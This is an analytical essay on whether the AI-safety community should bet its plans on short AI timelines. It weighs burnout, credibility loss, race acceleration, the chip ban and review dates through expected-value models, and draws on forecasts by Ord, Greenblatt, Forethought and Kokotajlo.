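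Delaying children is the hardest sacrifice to undo, because fertility declines with age and no later effort fully makes up for a long delay. Rodriguez mentions people in these fields who consider delaying or skipping parenthood because the next few years may be the most important of their careers. A two-year delay at 29 is usually a modest risk, but a woman who first delays at 34 and renews the decision every two years may find at 42 that she can no longer have children.

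The fear that a child wouldn't live to grow up is a separate reason not to have children, and it depends on both when transformative AI arrives and whether it is a disaster. On Ord's median of 2038, a child born in 2026 has about an even chance of turning 12 before it arrives. People who think disaster is likely could still reasonably hesitate. But someone who wants children and decides against having them because of a single predicted year is ignoring how uncertain the forecast is.

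### When a private cost becomes a public one

Burnout weakens the case for betting on short timelines only if it removes people or judgement that the world will need later. The evidence that it drives people out of AI safety is thin. People who consider leaving may not leave, and someone who burns out at 27 and takes a year off can be back at work long before 2040. The Constellation author describes one resident who arrived well connected and ready to change their life to work on AI safety, but soon burned out and moved back towards a conventional career. A few such losses matter little if others are waiting to take the job, but they matter more among the experienced people who train everyone else.

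Damage to judgement may be the bigger problem, because it can affect people who stay. Valentine says he has seen deceit about what projects were for, contempt for outsiders and a belief that the ends justify the means. He blames much of this on fear, and admits that he isn't blameless. Ambition could also explain the behaviour, so his account doesn't establish that fear caused it. Maslach and Leiter report that burned-out people have more conflict with colleagues and that burnout can spread through a workplace, though most of the research they review is correlational.

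Personal sacrifices could distort judgement too. Someone who decided against saving for a pension or starting a family because they expected advanced AI by 2030 may ignore evidence that it will come later, because accepting it would be painful. Having no savings also makes it harder to resign from an AI company on principle. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

A sprint can make sense if AI is likely to arrive soon. Suppose a researcher works flat out for two years, produces 20% more than usual in each, and then burns out and loses a year's work. If AI arrives at the end of the sprint, they have gained 0.4 of a year's work. If it arrives later, they have lost 0.6. If work is equally valuable in both cases, the sprint is worthwhile only if AI has more than a 60% chance of arriving by then. If work is four times as valuable in the early case, the threshold falls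 to about 27%. And if only three in ten researchers who sprint burn out, the average gain is 0.1 of a year's work even if AI is late.

The leverage argument can justify hard work even when the odds of short timelines are fairly modest, as long as the person doesn't burn out before the deadline. But one commenter on Valentine's essay had tried working harder, planning to recover later, and burned out so quickly that it wasn't worth it even in the short term.

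Another commenter agreed that people should sprint, but argued that they should relax more now and speed up as the end gets closer, unless they think it is less than two years away. By late 2026, some forecasters think something close to that. But the Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would be the start of the most dangerous period. Safety researchers would have to make some of their hardest decisions after it arrived, so even someone confident of short timelines has a reason to reach 2027 rested.

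## Which harms can be avoided without giving up the bet

A harm counts against betting on short timelines only if people can't make the bet without causing it. Harm that comes from betting carelessly is a reason to bet more carefully. For example, if a researcher preparing for AI in 2028 burns out from overwork, that doesn't show she should have prepared for 2040, because she could have prepared for 2028 and still taken a day off each week.

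Avoiding a harm often costs something, though, and that cost does count against the bet. The urgent plan in the earlier decision table gained 10 points if AI came early and did 3 points of damage if it came late. Suppose a more careful version does no damage but gains only 9. If *p* is the chance that AI comes early, the careful version is better whenever

*p* × 1 < (1 − *p*) × 3,

or whenever *p* is below 75%. The patient plan in that table beats the careful version only if *p* is below about 43%, compared with 50% for the careless version and 40% if avoiding the damage cost nothing. Most of the damage was therefore never a good argument against the bet.

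This reasoning works best for one person's choice. People control their own hours and wording, but not what others do once they believe AI is near. Someone trying to persuade thousands should count the harm those people will predictably do, even if each of them could have avoided it.

| Harm if AI comes late | Can people avoid it and still bet? | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout and lost savings | Mostly | Some hard months near a real deadline |
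| Burdensome testing and security rules | Partly | Opponents organise anyway |
| Lost credibility | Partly | Journalists turn ranges into dates, and critics blame the whole community |
| A faster race | Partly | People who build leading models to make AI safer also speed it up |
| Neglected research and training | A field can, but one person can't | Time spent preparing for 2028 is not spent on 2038 |
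| Stronger Chinese chipmaking because of the chip ban | No | Huawei gains customers and experience |

A faster AI race is the hardest of these harms to classify as avoidable or unavoidable. A campaigner can warn about AI without telling Congress that the winner will take everything, and a researcher can test models without founding a company. But Anthropic's influence over other developers depends on having one of the best models, and Amodei admits that this speeds up the field. People who bet in this way can't avoid making the race faster.

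The chip ban's harm is more clearly unavoidable, because the United States can't keep Nvidia's chips from Chinese companies without giving those companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

### Hedging and betting

Ord's rule is to plan for every plausible AI arrival date in proportion to its probability and to how much people can do about it. In his Forethought essay, he recommends hedging, which means working somewhat more on short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AI came early. Betting goes further and puts most of the effort into preparing for early AI.

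A simple model shows how far the leverage argument should push a hedge. Suppose a field has 100 people, and each doubling of the number working on a scenario adds the same amount of good. The best number to assign to short timelines is then

100 × *pL*ₛ / [*pL*ₛ + (1 − *p*)*L*ₗ],

where *L*ₛ and *L*ₗ are the leverage people have if AI comes early or late.

| Chance that AI comes early | Equal leverage | Twice the leverage if early | Four times the leverage if early |
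|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 people | 33 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 67 | 80 |
| 80% | 80 | 89 | 94 |

Even if AI is likely to arrive early and work on that scenario has strong leverage, a few people should prepare for a late arrival, because the first people to work on a neglected scenario achieve much more than the last to join a crowded one. The case for hedging depends on these diminishing returns. If the hundredth person were as useful as the first, everyone should work on whichever scenario had more expected impact.

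Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little against early AI. He suspects that people in AI safety have gone beyond hedging, but says it is hard to know what everyone is working on. A commenter on his essay disagreed, arguing that much of the field studies how to align AI, which may take longer than short timelines allow. The commenter added that research on AI's other problems rarely explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. If that is right, people can talk constantly about 2028 and still prepare mostly for later. The commenter wanted more work on lengthening timelines.

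Planning for a wide range of dates has a downside if AI comes early. For example, Ord advises people to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. That makes sense if AI arrives in 2035 and those leaders are out of power by then, but if it arrives in 2028, most of them will probably still be in charge, and access to them could matter a great deal.

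### Dividing the work

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord wants somebody to prepare for each plausible period while individuals specialise. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it. Ord thinks some people avoid slow projects because they would feel foolish if AI arrived first, but that wouldn't mean they had been wrong to start one.

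A person's role is a good guide to which timelines they should plan for. Delaney suggests that people in key government jobs and at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines. The type of work matters too. Policy work inside an AI company can produce results very quickly, and work on US government policy is useful on almost any timeline. Work on policy in China or in middle powers matters more if AI comes later.

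Dividing the work this way barely weakens the bet. A 17-year-old who prepares for 2038 takes almost nothing away from a senior researcher at an AI company, because the teenager could have done little by 2028 anyway.

But somebody has to check how the field divides its work, or people who specialise in early AI can only hope that others are preparing for late AI. A commenter on Valentine's essay about 2028 described how gaps can arise even if all funders correctly agree on which projects matter most. If each funder pays for only the top few, projects that help within ten years may get all the money, while those that take 30 years get none. Delaney says it would be interesting to analyse how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline.

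One of Delaney's readers proposed a grid with projects down the side, timelines along the top and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Even ratings of high, medium and low would help funders find projects useful on every timeline and gaps nobody is filling.

### Laws with expiry or review dates

Legislators can put an end date on an urgent law so that it lapses if AI develops more slowly than expected. This works best for rules whose harm ends when they lapse, such as mandatory testing before release. An end date would help much less with the chip ban, because Huawei would keep the experience it had gained.

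An expiry date can also remove protection just when people need it. A five-year testing law passed in 2027 would lapse in 2032, six years before Ord's median date for transformative AI. Companies that disliked the law might wait for it to end.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee a careful review either. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire too, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006.

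Whether a halt to AI development ends by default matters more than the date it is due to end. Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. According to Wiblin, Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence, though he accepts that it could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race if it ended.

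A review date without automatic expiry is a reasonable compromise for rules that require testing. Legislators have to look at the evidence, but the rule stays if they can't agree. They could also apply the rule only to models above a set capability level, so that it imposes little burden until dangerous models exist and nobody has to predict when that will be. Choosing that level is difficult, as the dispute over California's SB 1047 showed.

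### Valentine's 2028 checkpoint

People can also agree in advance on when to reconsider a bet. In mid-2025, Valentine proposed that the AI safety community pause and rethink its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still felt much the same. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a certain level. He expected that without such a commitment, people would say in 2028 that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but AI was still just around the corner.

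Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the date didn't fit most people's forecasts. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AI would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037. He estimated that the proposal made no sense for about 80% of the predictions on record. Valentine hadn't realised this, because almost everyone he heard was worried about the next few years. He accepted that choosing a shared date was much harder than he had thought.

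The more likely a forecaster said AI was to arrive before 2028, the more your confidence in them should fall if it doesn't. Suppose you trust a forecaster and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gave AI a 1% chance of arriving before 2028. If the forecaster gave it 10% and it doesn't arrive, your confidence that the forecaster had the better model should fall only from 50% to about 48%. If the forecaster gave it 50%, your confidence should fall to about 34%.

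Habryka was right in 2025, but his objection no longer applies to the AI Futures Project, because Lifland and colleagues now put a lot of probability on 2027. By January 2028 we will therefore have a real test of their forecasts, but still little evidence about Ord's.

The test will be fair only if nobody slows AI down substantially, because the forecasts assume that nobody will. Valentine foresaw that people could explain away a failed warning by claiming it had worked. A good trigger would therefore specify in advance how large a slowdown would excuse a failed forecast. Anthropic's six-week delay wouldn't excuse a forecast that was wrong by a year, but a binding international pause would.

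A trigger also has to be measurable, and Valentine admitted that he couldn't define what would count as a situation that felt much the same. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raised a similar problem with Anthropic's forecast, which it estimated had about a 6% chance of coming true. It called for a more precise prediction, with intermediate ones that people could check.

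*AI 2027* did include such predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* to estimate when later events in the scenario might happen. At the pace they measured in February, the scenario's move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than during 2027. Tracking like this can also show that AI is coming sooner than expected, as METR's findings did in November, whereas a checkpoint in 2028 can only show that it is late.

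Another option is to watch how fast AI companies add computing power. One commenter on Valentine's essay expected this growth to slow substantially by around 2030, because spending can't keep rising so quickly. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, there will be more reason to expect a long wait. The commenter thought 2032 or 2034 would be a more sensible checkpoint, but wasn't sure that a shared date was worth having.

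Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the result. A community can't bind its members, and another critic predicted that both sides would feel vindicated in 2028. A funder could make a firmer promise, such as moving a fifth of its budget to slower research and training if there has been no Superhuman AI Researcher and no major slowdown by January 2028.

The money shouldn't all go to preparing for a new date such as 2031. The AI Futures Project expects that if timelines appear to lengthen, its forecasters may become less certain, because the remaining probability will be spread over more years.

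### Keeping the message urgent

These remedies could make warnings less effective. A public checkpoint gives a reluctant official an excuse to do nothing until 2028. Ranges are also harder to remember than dates. A commenter on Ord's essay had told people "between 2030 and 2040", and most thought it was uselessly vague. Someone else suggested giving a median with a lower and an upper figure, but the first commenter thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew.

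In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a concrete scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument. He thought the title "AI 2027" had made people focus on the year more than the team expected, but that many had rightly concluded that AI could come quickly.

A scenario can be concrete without a year in its title. A co-author said in the comments on Ord's essay that the team kept 2027 partly because changing the year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them seem too confident. AI 2027 could have kept its month-by-month detail, used another title and put the team's median forecasts on the first page.

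Careful wording still can't control what journalists write. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings about the year. The misleading articles appeared two months later, and some mixed up the two forecasters' numbers even though the website stated whose they were.

A probability can be enough to justify urgent action. Ord compares governments to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as if it won't. Experiments about icy roads also suggest that giving people probabilities can improve their decisions. But Ord expects many ministers who hear about the uncertainty to choose whichever timeline suits them, and a range makes that easier than a single alarming date.

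Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying what has to happen before AI arrives, as well as when it might. Lifland and colleagues did so in November, when they published their forecast alongside a call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But their headline ended "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", without a probability or any mention of a slowdown, so anyone who read only the headline would have learned little more than a date.

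## Whether the harms outweigh the extra influence

Even a careful bet on short timelines can do some damage if AI comes late, so it matters how much damage is too much. Let *p* be the chance that AI comes early, *G* the good an urgent plan does in that case, and *D* the damage it does if AI comes late. The bet pays when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *D* / *G* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.2, Ord's probability of an arrival within five years, the fraction on the right is 1/4, so damage above a quarter of the gain makes the bet not worth taking. At *p* = 0.5, the damage would have to exceed the whole gain.

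| Chance that AI comes early | Damage that defeats the bet, as a share of the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 35% | 54% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 65% | 186% |

Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%. He and Ord could agree that a plan would do half as much harm if timelines are long as it would do good if they are short, and still disagree about whether to follow it if they give short timelines different odds.

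Most of the damage is uncertain, so *D* has to be an average. Suppose the full loss of credibility described earlier has a 24% chance of happening if AI comes late, and would undo as much good as the plan achieves if AI comes early. Then *D* is 24% of *G*, and at *p* = 0.2 the bet is barely worth taking, so even a modest additional harm would make it not worth taking.

These calculations compare the urgent plan with doing nothing, which should be easy to beat. With the numbers in the earlier decision table, the urgent plan beats doing nothing only if *p* is above about 23%, so someone with Ord's probabilities would do better by doing nothing.

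### When the bet changes the odds

A plan that makes an early arrival more likely has a further cost. Suppose it raises *p* by *δ*, and a late arrival is better than an early one by Δ before anyone follows the plan. The bet then pays only when

(*p* + *δ*) × *G* − (1 − *p* − *δ*) × *D* > *δ* × Δ.

In a hypothetical case, the risk of an AI takeover is 40% if AI comes early and 20% if it comes late, so Δ is 20 percentage points. A safety team at a leading AI company can cut the early risk by one percentage point. Its work does no damage if AI comes late, but it also helps the company build AI faster. If the initial probability of early arrival, *p*, is 0.2, the team does net harm if it raises that probability by more than about 1.05 percentage points. At *p* = 0.5, the limit is about 2.6 points.

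Ord puts a 20% chance on AI arriving in the next five years and 50% on the next 12, or roughly four points a year in between. On his timelines, bringing AI forward by three months would therefore raise the chance of an early arrival by about one percentage point. Few teams could do that, but few could cut the risk of takeover by a whole point either. A researcher who brings AI forward by a single day would have to cut the early risk by about a hundredth of a point to break even.

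The same term can make a plan worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose a campaign for a slowdown would cut the early risk by one percentage point and add half a point to the late risk. At *p* = 0.2 it isn't worthwhile, because the harm is half as large as the gain but four times as likely to occur. But if the campaign also lowers the chance of an early arrival by two points, it does more good than harm. For anyone whose work affects the pace of AI development, the direction of that effect can matter more than all the other terms in the sum.

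### Forethought's estimates

All of this assumes that a late arrival is better than an early one, which depends partly on how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. Taylor and MacAskill estimated this in January 2026 for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* they multiply the probabilities of avoiding four kinds of failure:

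- fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost everything
- another catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, ruins the future
- too few people with good enough values have power
- people settle on the wrong values, or can't strike bargains with those who hold different ones

On the resulting scale, 0 is the value of an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
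|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, mostly because he doubts that people with good enough values will have power. He puts the chance of this at 16% for 2027, while Taylor puts it at 57%. But which date to prepare for depends on the ratio of the future's value between dates, and their ratios are closer. The future is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 54% more on MacAskill's.

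Those percentages are also how much more someone would have to cut the risk of takeover in 2027 than in 2035 to have more leverage in 2027. They leave out how likely each date is. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the person would need to cut the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 to justify preparing for that date. If 2027 is twice as likely, about 0.65 to 0.77 times as much would be enough.

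Taylor and MacAskill think the threshold is harder to clear for funders than for people who can start useful work immediately. If AI comes soon, talent will probably be scarcer than money. If it comes later, they expect slower progress once AI takes over AI research, so funders may have a long period when they can pay for human-level AI researchers that people can still control. They could then hire as many copies of a good one as they could afford. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups, Forethought's note tentatively recommends planning around dates like 2045. That work is worth nothing if AI takes over, which, according to the note, is less likely on longer timelines.

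When the note's advice about 2027 was published, the end of that year was almost two years away. It is now 13 months away. METR's findings have made such a short timeline more likely, but anyone starting today has much less time to reduce the risk.

The estimates are also fragile. Taylor and MacAskill had expected the future to look better the later AI came, but changed their minds largely because they thought China would be more likely to lead by 2045. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so her inputs make the future worth about 75% more if AI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2045, not 93% more.

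If the takeover risk is 40% in 2027 and 20% on the later dates, as imagined above, Taylor's numbers give the future an expected value of 0.126 for 2027, 0.216 for 2035 and, with the corrected product, 0.126 for 2045. Bringing AI forward from 2045 to 2027 would then leave the expected value unchanged, even though it doubled the risk of takeover. This odd result seems more likely to be a reason not to rely heavily on the estimates than a surprising discovery.

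None of these figures include the harm from backfire. Taylor and MacAskill compare how much good people could do on each date, and they mention only one effect of urgent work on a world where AI arrives later, the benefit of building a research community.

A bet on short timelines is harder to justify if it does damage when timelines are long. Suppose a plan cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI comes in 2027 but raises it by *x* points if AI comes in 2035. Each point of added risk does more harm in the 2035 case because that future is worth more. If the two dates are equally likely, the plan does more harm than good once *x* passes about 0.78 on Taylor's numbers or 0.65 on MacAskill's. If 2027 has a one-in-five chance and 2035 has the rest, the limit is between 0.16 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 if both futures were worth the same.

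### Whether urgent work carries over

The main disagreement is over how much damage to expect. In a reply to Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt claims that urgent work mostly remains useful if timelines prove long and does little harm, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if they prove short. Ord is more worried. He imagines a 2035 in which people working on AI risk have lost much of their influence because so many years have passed without the changes they warned about.

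The earlier leverage condition can include this dispute. Let *k* be how many times as much good urgent work does if AI comes early as patient work does if AI comes late. Let *s* be what the urgent work is worth in the late world, as a share of what patient work would be worth there. It is positive if the urgent work carries over and negative if it backfires. If patient work achieves nothing when AI comes early, the urgent plan is better whenever

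*k* > (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

| What urgent work is worth if AI comes late | Leverage needed at *p* = 0.2 | Leverage needed at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of what patient work is worth | 1 | 0.25 |
| Half | 2 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 4 | 1 |
| Damage half as large as the good patient work does | 6 | 1.5 |
| Damage equally large | 8 | 2 |

What short-timelines work does if AI comes late can matter as much as the probability that AI comes late. Someone who thinks AI will probably come late, but that three-quarters of the work's value would carry over, needs almost no extra leverage to justify acting on short timelines. If they instead expected the work to do serious damage, they would need six or eight times as much leverage.

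Technical research fits Greenblatt's claim best. A method for monitoring the AI models of 2027 may need rewriting by 2035, but the people who built it will still know how to build another. Even so, the work may carry over less well than the researchers expect. Commenting on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, David Manheim argued that superintelligence could take a long time even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning the early AGI wouldn't necessarily solve the problems posed by superintelligence. On that view, people who bet correctly on early AGI might still need long-term research.

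The claim is less convincing for training and field-building, because an urgent project doesn't replace a ten-year plan to build an institution. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon projects that might have worked but wouldn't have peaked until 2029, and then spend months looking for something faster. They lose out no matter when AI arrives, because the search produces nothing. Ord made the related argument to Wiblin that losing up to half of a slow project's expected value hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the quick alternative. Projects that good are rare, and people are bad at recognising them in advance. But most of what the field loses here is opportunity cost, so *s* is low but not negative.

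For public warnings, *s* can easily be negative if a forecaster names a year and it passes without the predicted event. But the studies of false alarms suggest that the loss of trust would be partial, and a warning may also have a lasting benefit, such as an official who now follows the subject. Greenblatt's claim is plausible for warnings that give a range, but much less plausible for those that confidently name a date.

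Burnout affects both *G* and *D*. Anna Salamon argues in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that the approach of powerful AI mostly doesn't justify exhausting people or using up long-term resources. The resources she would like to have as AI approaches include accurate trust in one another's words, integrity under pressure and practice at completing projects. All of these would help in 2028 as well as in 2038, so someone who uses them up in a hurry lowers *G* as well as raising *D*, which makes the bet worse on any timeline.

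The race between developers is the clearest exception to Greenblatt's claim, since even a company founded to build AI carefully can speed up the field. Worry about a rival helped to create OpenAI, so the reasons people give can matter a great deal before a company is founded. A defender of the claim could reply that AI companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever reasons their staff gave, which may be true of companies that already exist.

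A national policy such as the chip ban is a different case, because it can change what another country does for decades. Greenblatt was writing about where people should direct their work, so we can infer little about export controls from his claims about a typical research project.

On this evidence, he is right about most jobs in AI safety but wrong about some of the most consequential decisions. An average over everyone's work would hide this, because one company or policy could do most of the damage while thousands of other projects do no harm.

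### A deadline before transformative AI

People can lose their influence over AI before it transforms anything. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that planners should care about the point of no return, the day on which they can no longer do much to reduce the risk. That day might come years before AI has taken control of anything.

Kokotajlo gives three examples of how people might lose control. A company might have an unreleased superhuman AI that it doesn't know how to align, while rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to build their own. Weaker AI systems might be earning so much money that nobody has the political power to slow development. Or AI-powered persuasion might have made public debate so tribal that governments can no longer take the risks seriously. He adds that people may lose control gradually and may already have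 begun to.

The bet looks better if the point of no return comes before transformative AI. If it comes two years before, then a point of no return within five years means transformative AI within seven. Drawing a straight line between the two points on Ord's distribution puts the chance of that at about 29%, instead of 20%. The damage would then have to reach 40% of the gain, rather than 25%, to make the bet a bad one.

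But even if AI comes late, the deadline for useful decisions falls before it arrives. If AI comes in 2038 and the last useful decisions come in 2034, a field that discredits itself in 2028 has six years to recover instead of ten. Kokotajlo's third example also includes the possibility that the community working on AI risk breaks up or becomes worse at finding the truth. Careless urgency could cause either, so a community trying to act before an early point of no return might create a later one by losing its judgement or its audience.

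Many important decisions may also come later than AI timelines suggest. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* proposes replacing a single deadline with a spread of decisions, some before transformative AI and some after it. If humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI, people will still have to decide how to use it. Greenblatt, for example, gives the full automation of AI research a 50% chance by March 2031, but he endorsed rough figures that put 60% of the importance of decisions after 2032.

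The essay then multiplies each period's share by how much leverage people might have in it.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and would make someone 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. The degree is slightly better than starting work immediately under the unadjusted shares, but clearly worse under the adjusted shares, because the student would miss the period that counts most.

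The essay crudely adapts its multipliers from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question, and acknowledges that they may be totally wrong. That hardly matters for this degree, because if leverage is the same in both periods from 2029 to 2036, starting work is the better choice whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as high. With a multiplier of three, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be worth taking. Many people could honestly expect a multiplier above 1.2, though a student with no experience might have little leverage before 2029 whatever the average is.

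The adjusted shares support urgent action less strongly when that action also does damage. Even with the years before 2029 given triple weight, 56% of the total falls in later years. An urgent strategy that makes the field 10% more effective until the end of 2028 would therefore do net harm if it made the field more than about 8% less effective from then on. So the same weighting can give a student good reason to skip a degree without justifying the field in damaging its reputation.

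### A counter-wager or a discount

The harms justify rejecting an urgent plan only if they make it worse than its alternative. Smaller harms make the plan less valuable, but people should still follow it, with less enthusiasm or in a different way. People can at least roughly estimate the probabilities and stakes of AI arriving early or late, unlike those of the rival gods in the objection to Pascal's wager, so whether the harms outweigh the extra influence can differ from one action to another.

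For most individual jobs, the harms reduce the benefit of extra influence but don't outweigh it. A researcher who tests current models for dangerous behaviour isn't predicting when the world will end or sending customers to Huawei. If she takes her holidays and trains a junior colleague, *D* may be close to zero. Her choice then depends on her leverage and on what else she could do, much as it would if there were no risk of backfire.

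The harms of starting another leading AI company can be large enough to offset the extra influence it would bring. In the example where takeover risk is 40% if AI arrives early and 20% if it arrives late, a company that raised the chance of early arrival by five points would raise the overall risk by one point. If *p* starts at 0.2, the company would have to cut the early risk by four points to make up for that. A founder may believe the company can do this, but the founder has an interest in believing it, and nobody can check it in time.

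The chip ban lies in between, because nobody knows how much it will strengthen China's chip industry. At *p* = 0.5, a government could reasonably accept some risk of helping Huawei in exchange for a large advantage in the next few years. At *p* = 0.1, the same ban would do more expected harm than good if the later damage were just over a tenth as large as the early benefit.

A whole field has a further reason to favour the early date, because its members can switch to preparing for the late date if AI doesn't come early. Suppose a field has 100 people, AI comes in either five or 15 years, and each doubling of the work done by then adds the same amount of good. If everyone prepares for the early date first, they put in 500 person-years before it. If AI doesn't come then, they still have ten years, or 1,000 person-years, to prepare for the late date. If they instead split evenly for the first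 five years, they put in 250 person-years for the early date and 1,250 for the late one. Splitting therefore halves the work done for the early date and adds only a quarter to the work done for the late one.

At even odds, then, the field should concentrate on the early date unless doing so would make it more than 37.5% less effective over the following ten years, in which case an even split would be better. But the answer changes quickly with the odds.

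| Chance that AI comes in five years | Loss of later effectiveness that makes an even split better |
|---|---|
| 20% | None needed; splitting is already slightly better |
| 35% | 14% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 65% | 65% |

This model formalizes Delaney's point about switching and has the same weakness. It treats a person-year in 2036 as a substitute for one in 2027, which is wrong for work that has to happen in a fixed order. A field that trains nobody for five years can't make up for it by assigning more people to teach in the sixth, because some of the people it needs as teachers won't have been trained. A sensible field would therefore first protect training and institutions that are slow to build, and plan most other work around the early date.

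Individuals can also misjudge this tradeoff because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a public prediction does 5 points of good if AI comes early. If AI comes late, each of the 1,000 people in the field loses 0.01 points of influence, or 10 points in total. The prediction is worth making only if the chance of an early arrival is above 67%, but forecasters who count only their own loss would make it at almost any odds.

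Ord thinks the mistake is to treat one date as certain when everyone else is doing the same. He uses the example of a town near a volcano to show that a field or a government can prepare for both short and long timelines, even though one person can't. If the volcano might erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan. If it might take ten, the town also has time to build earthworks to divert the lava. A mayor can fund both, as long as the evacuation planners don't spend the earthworks budget.
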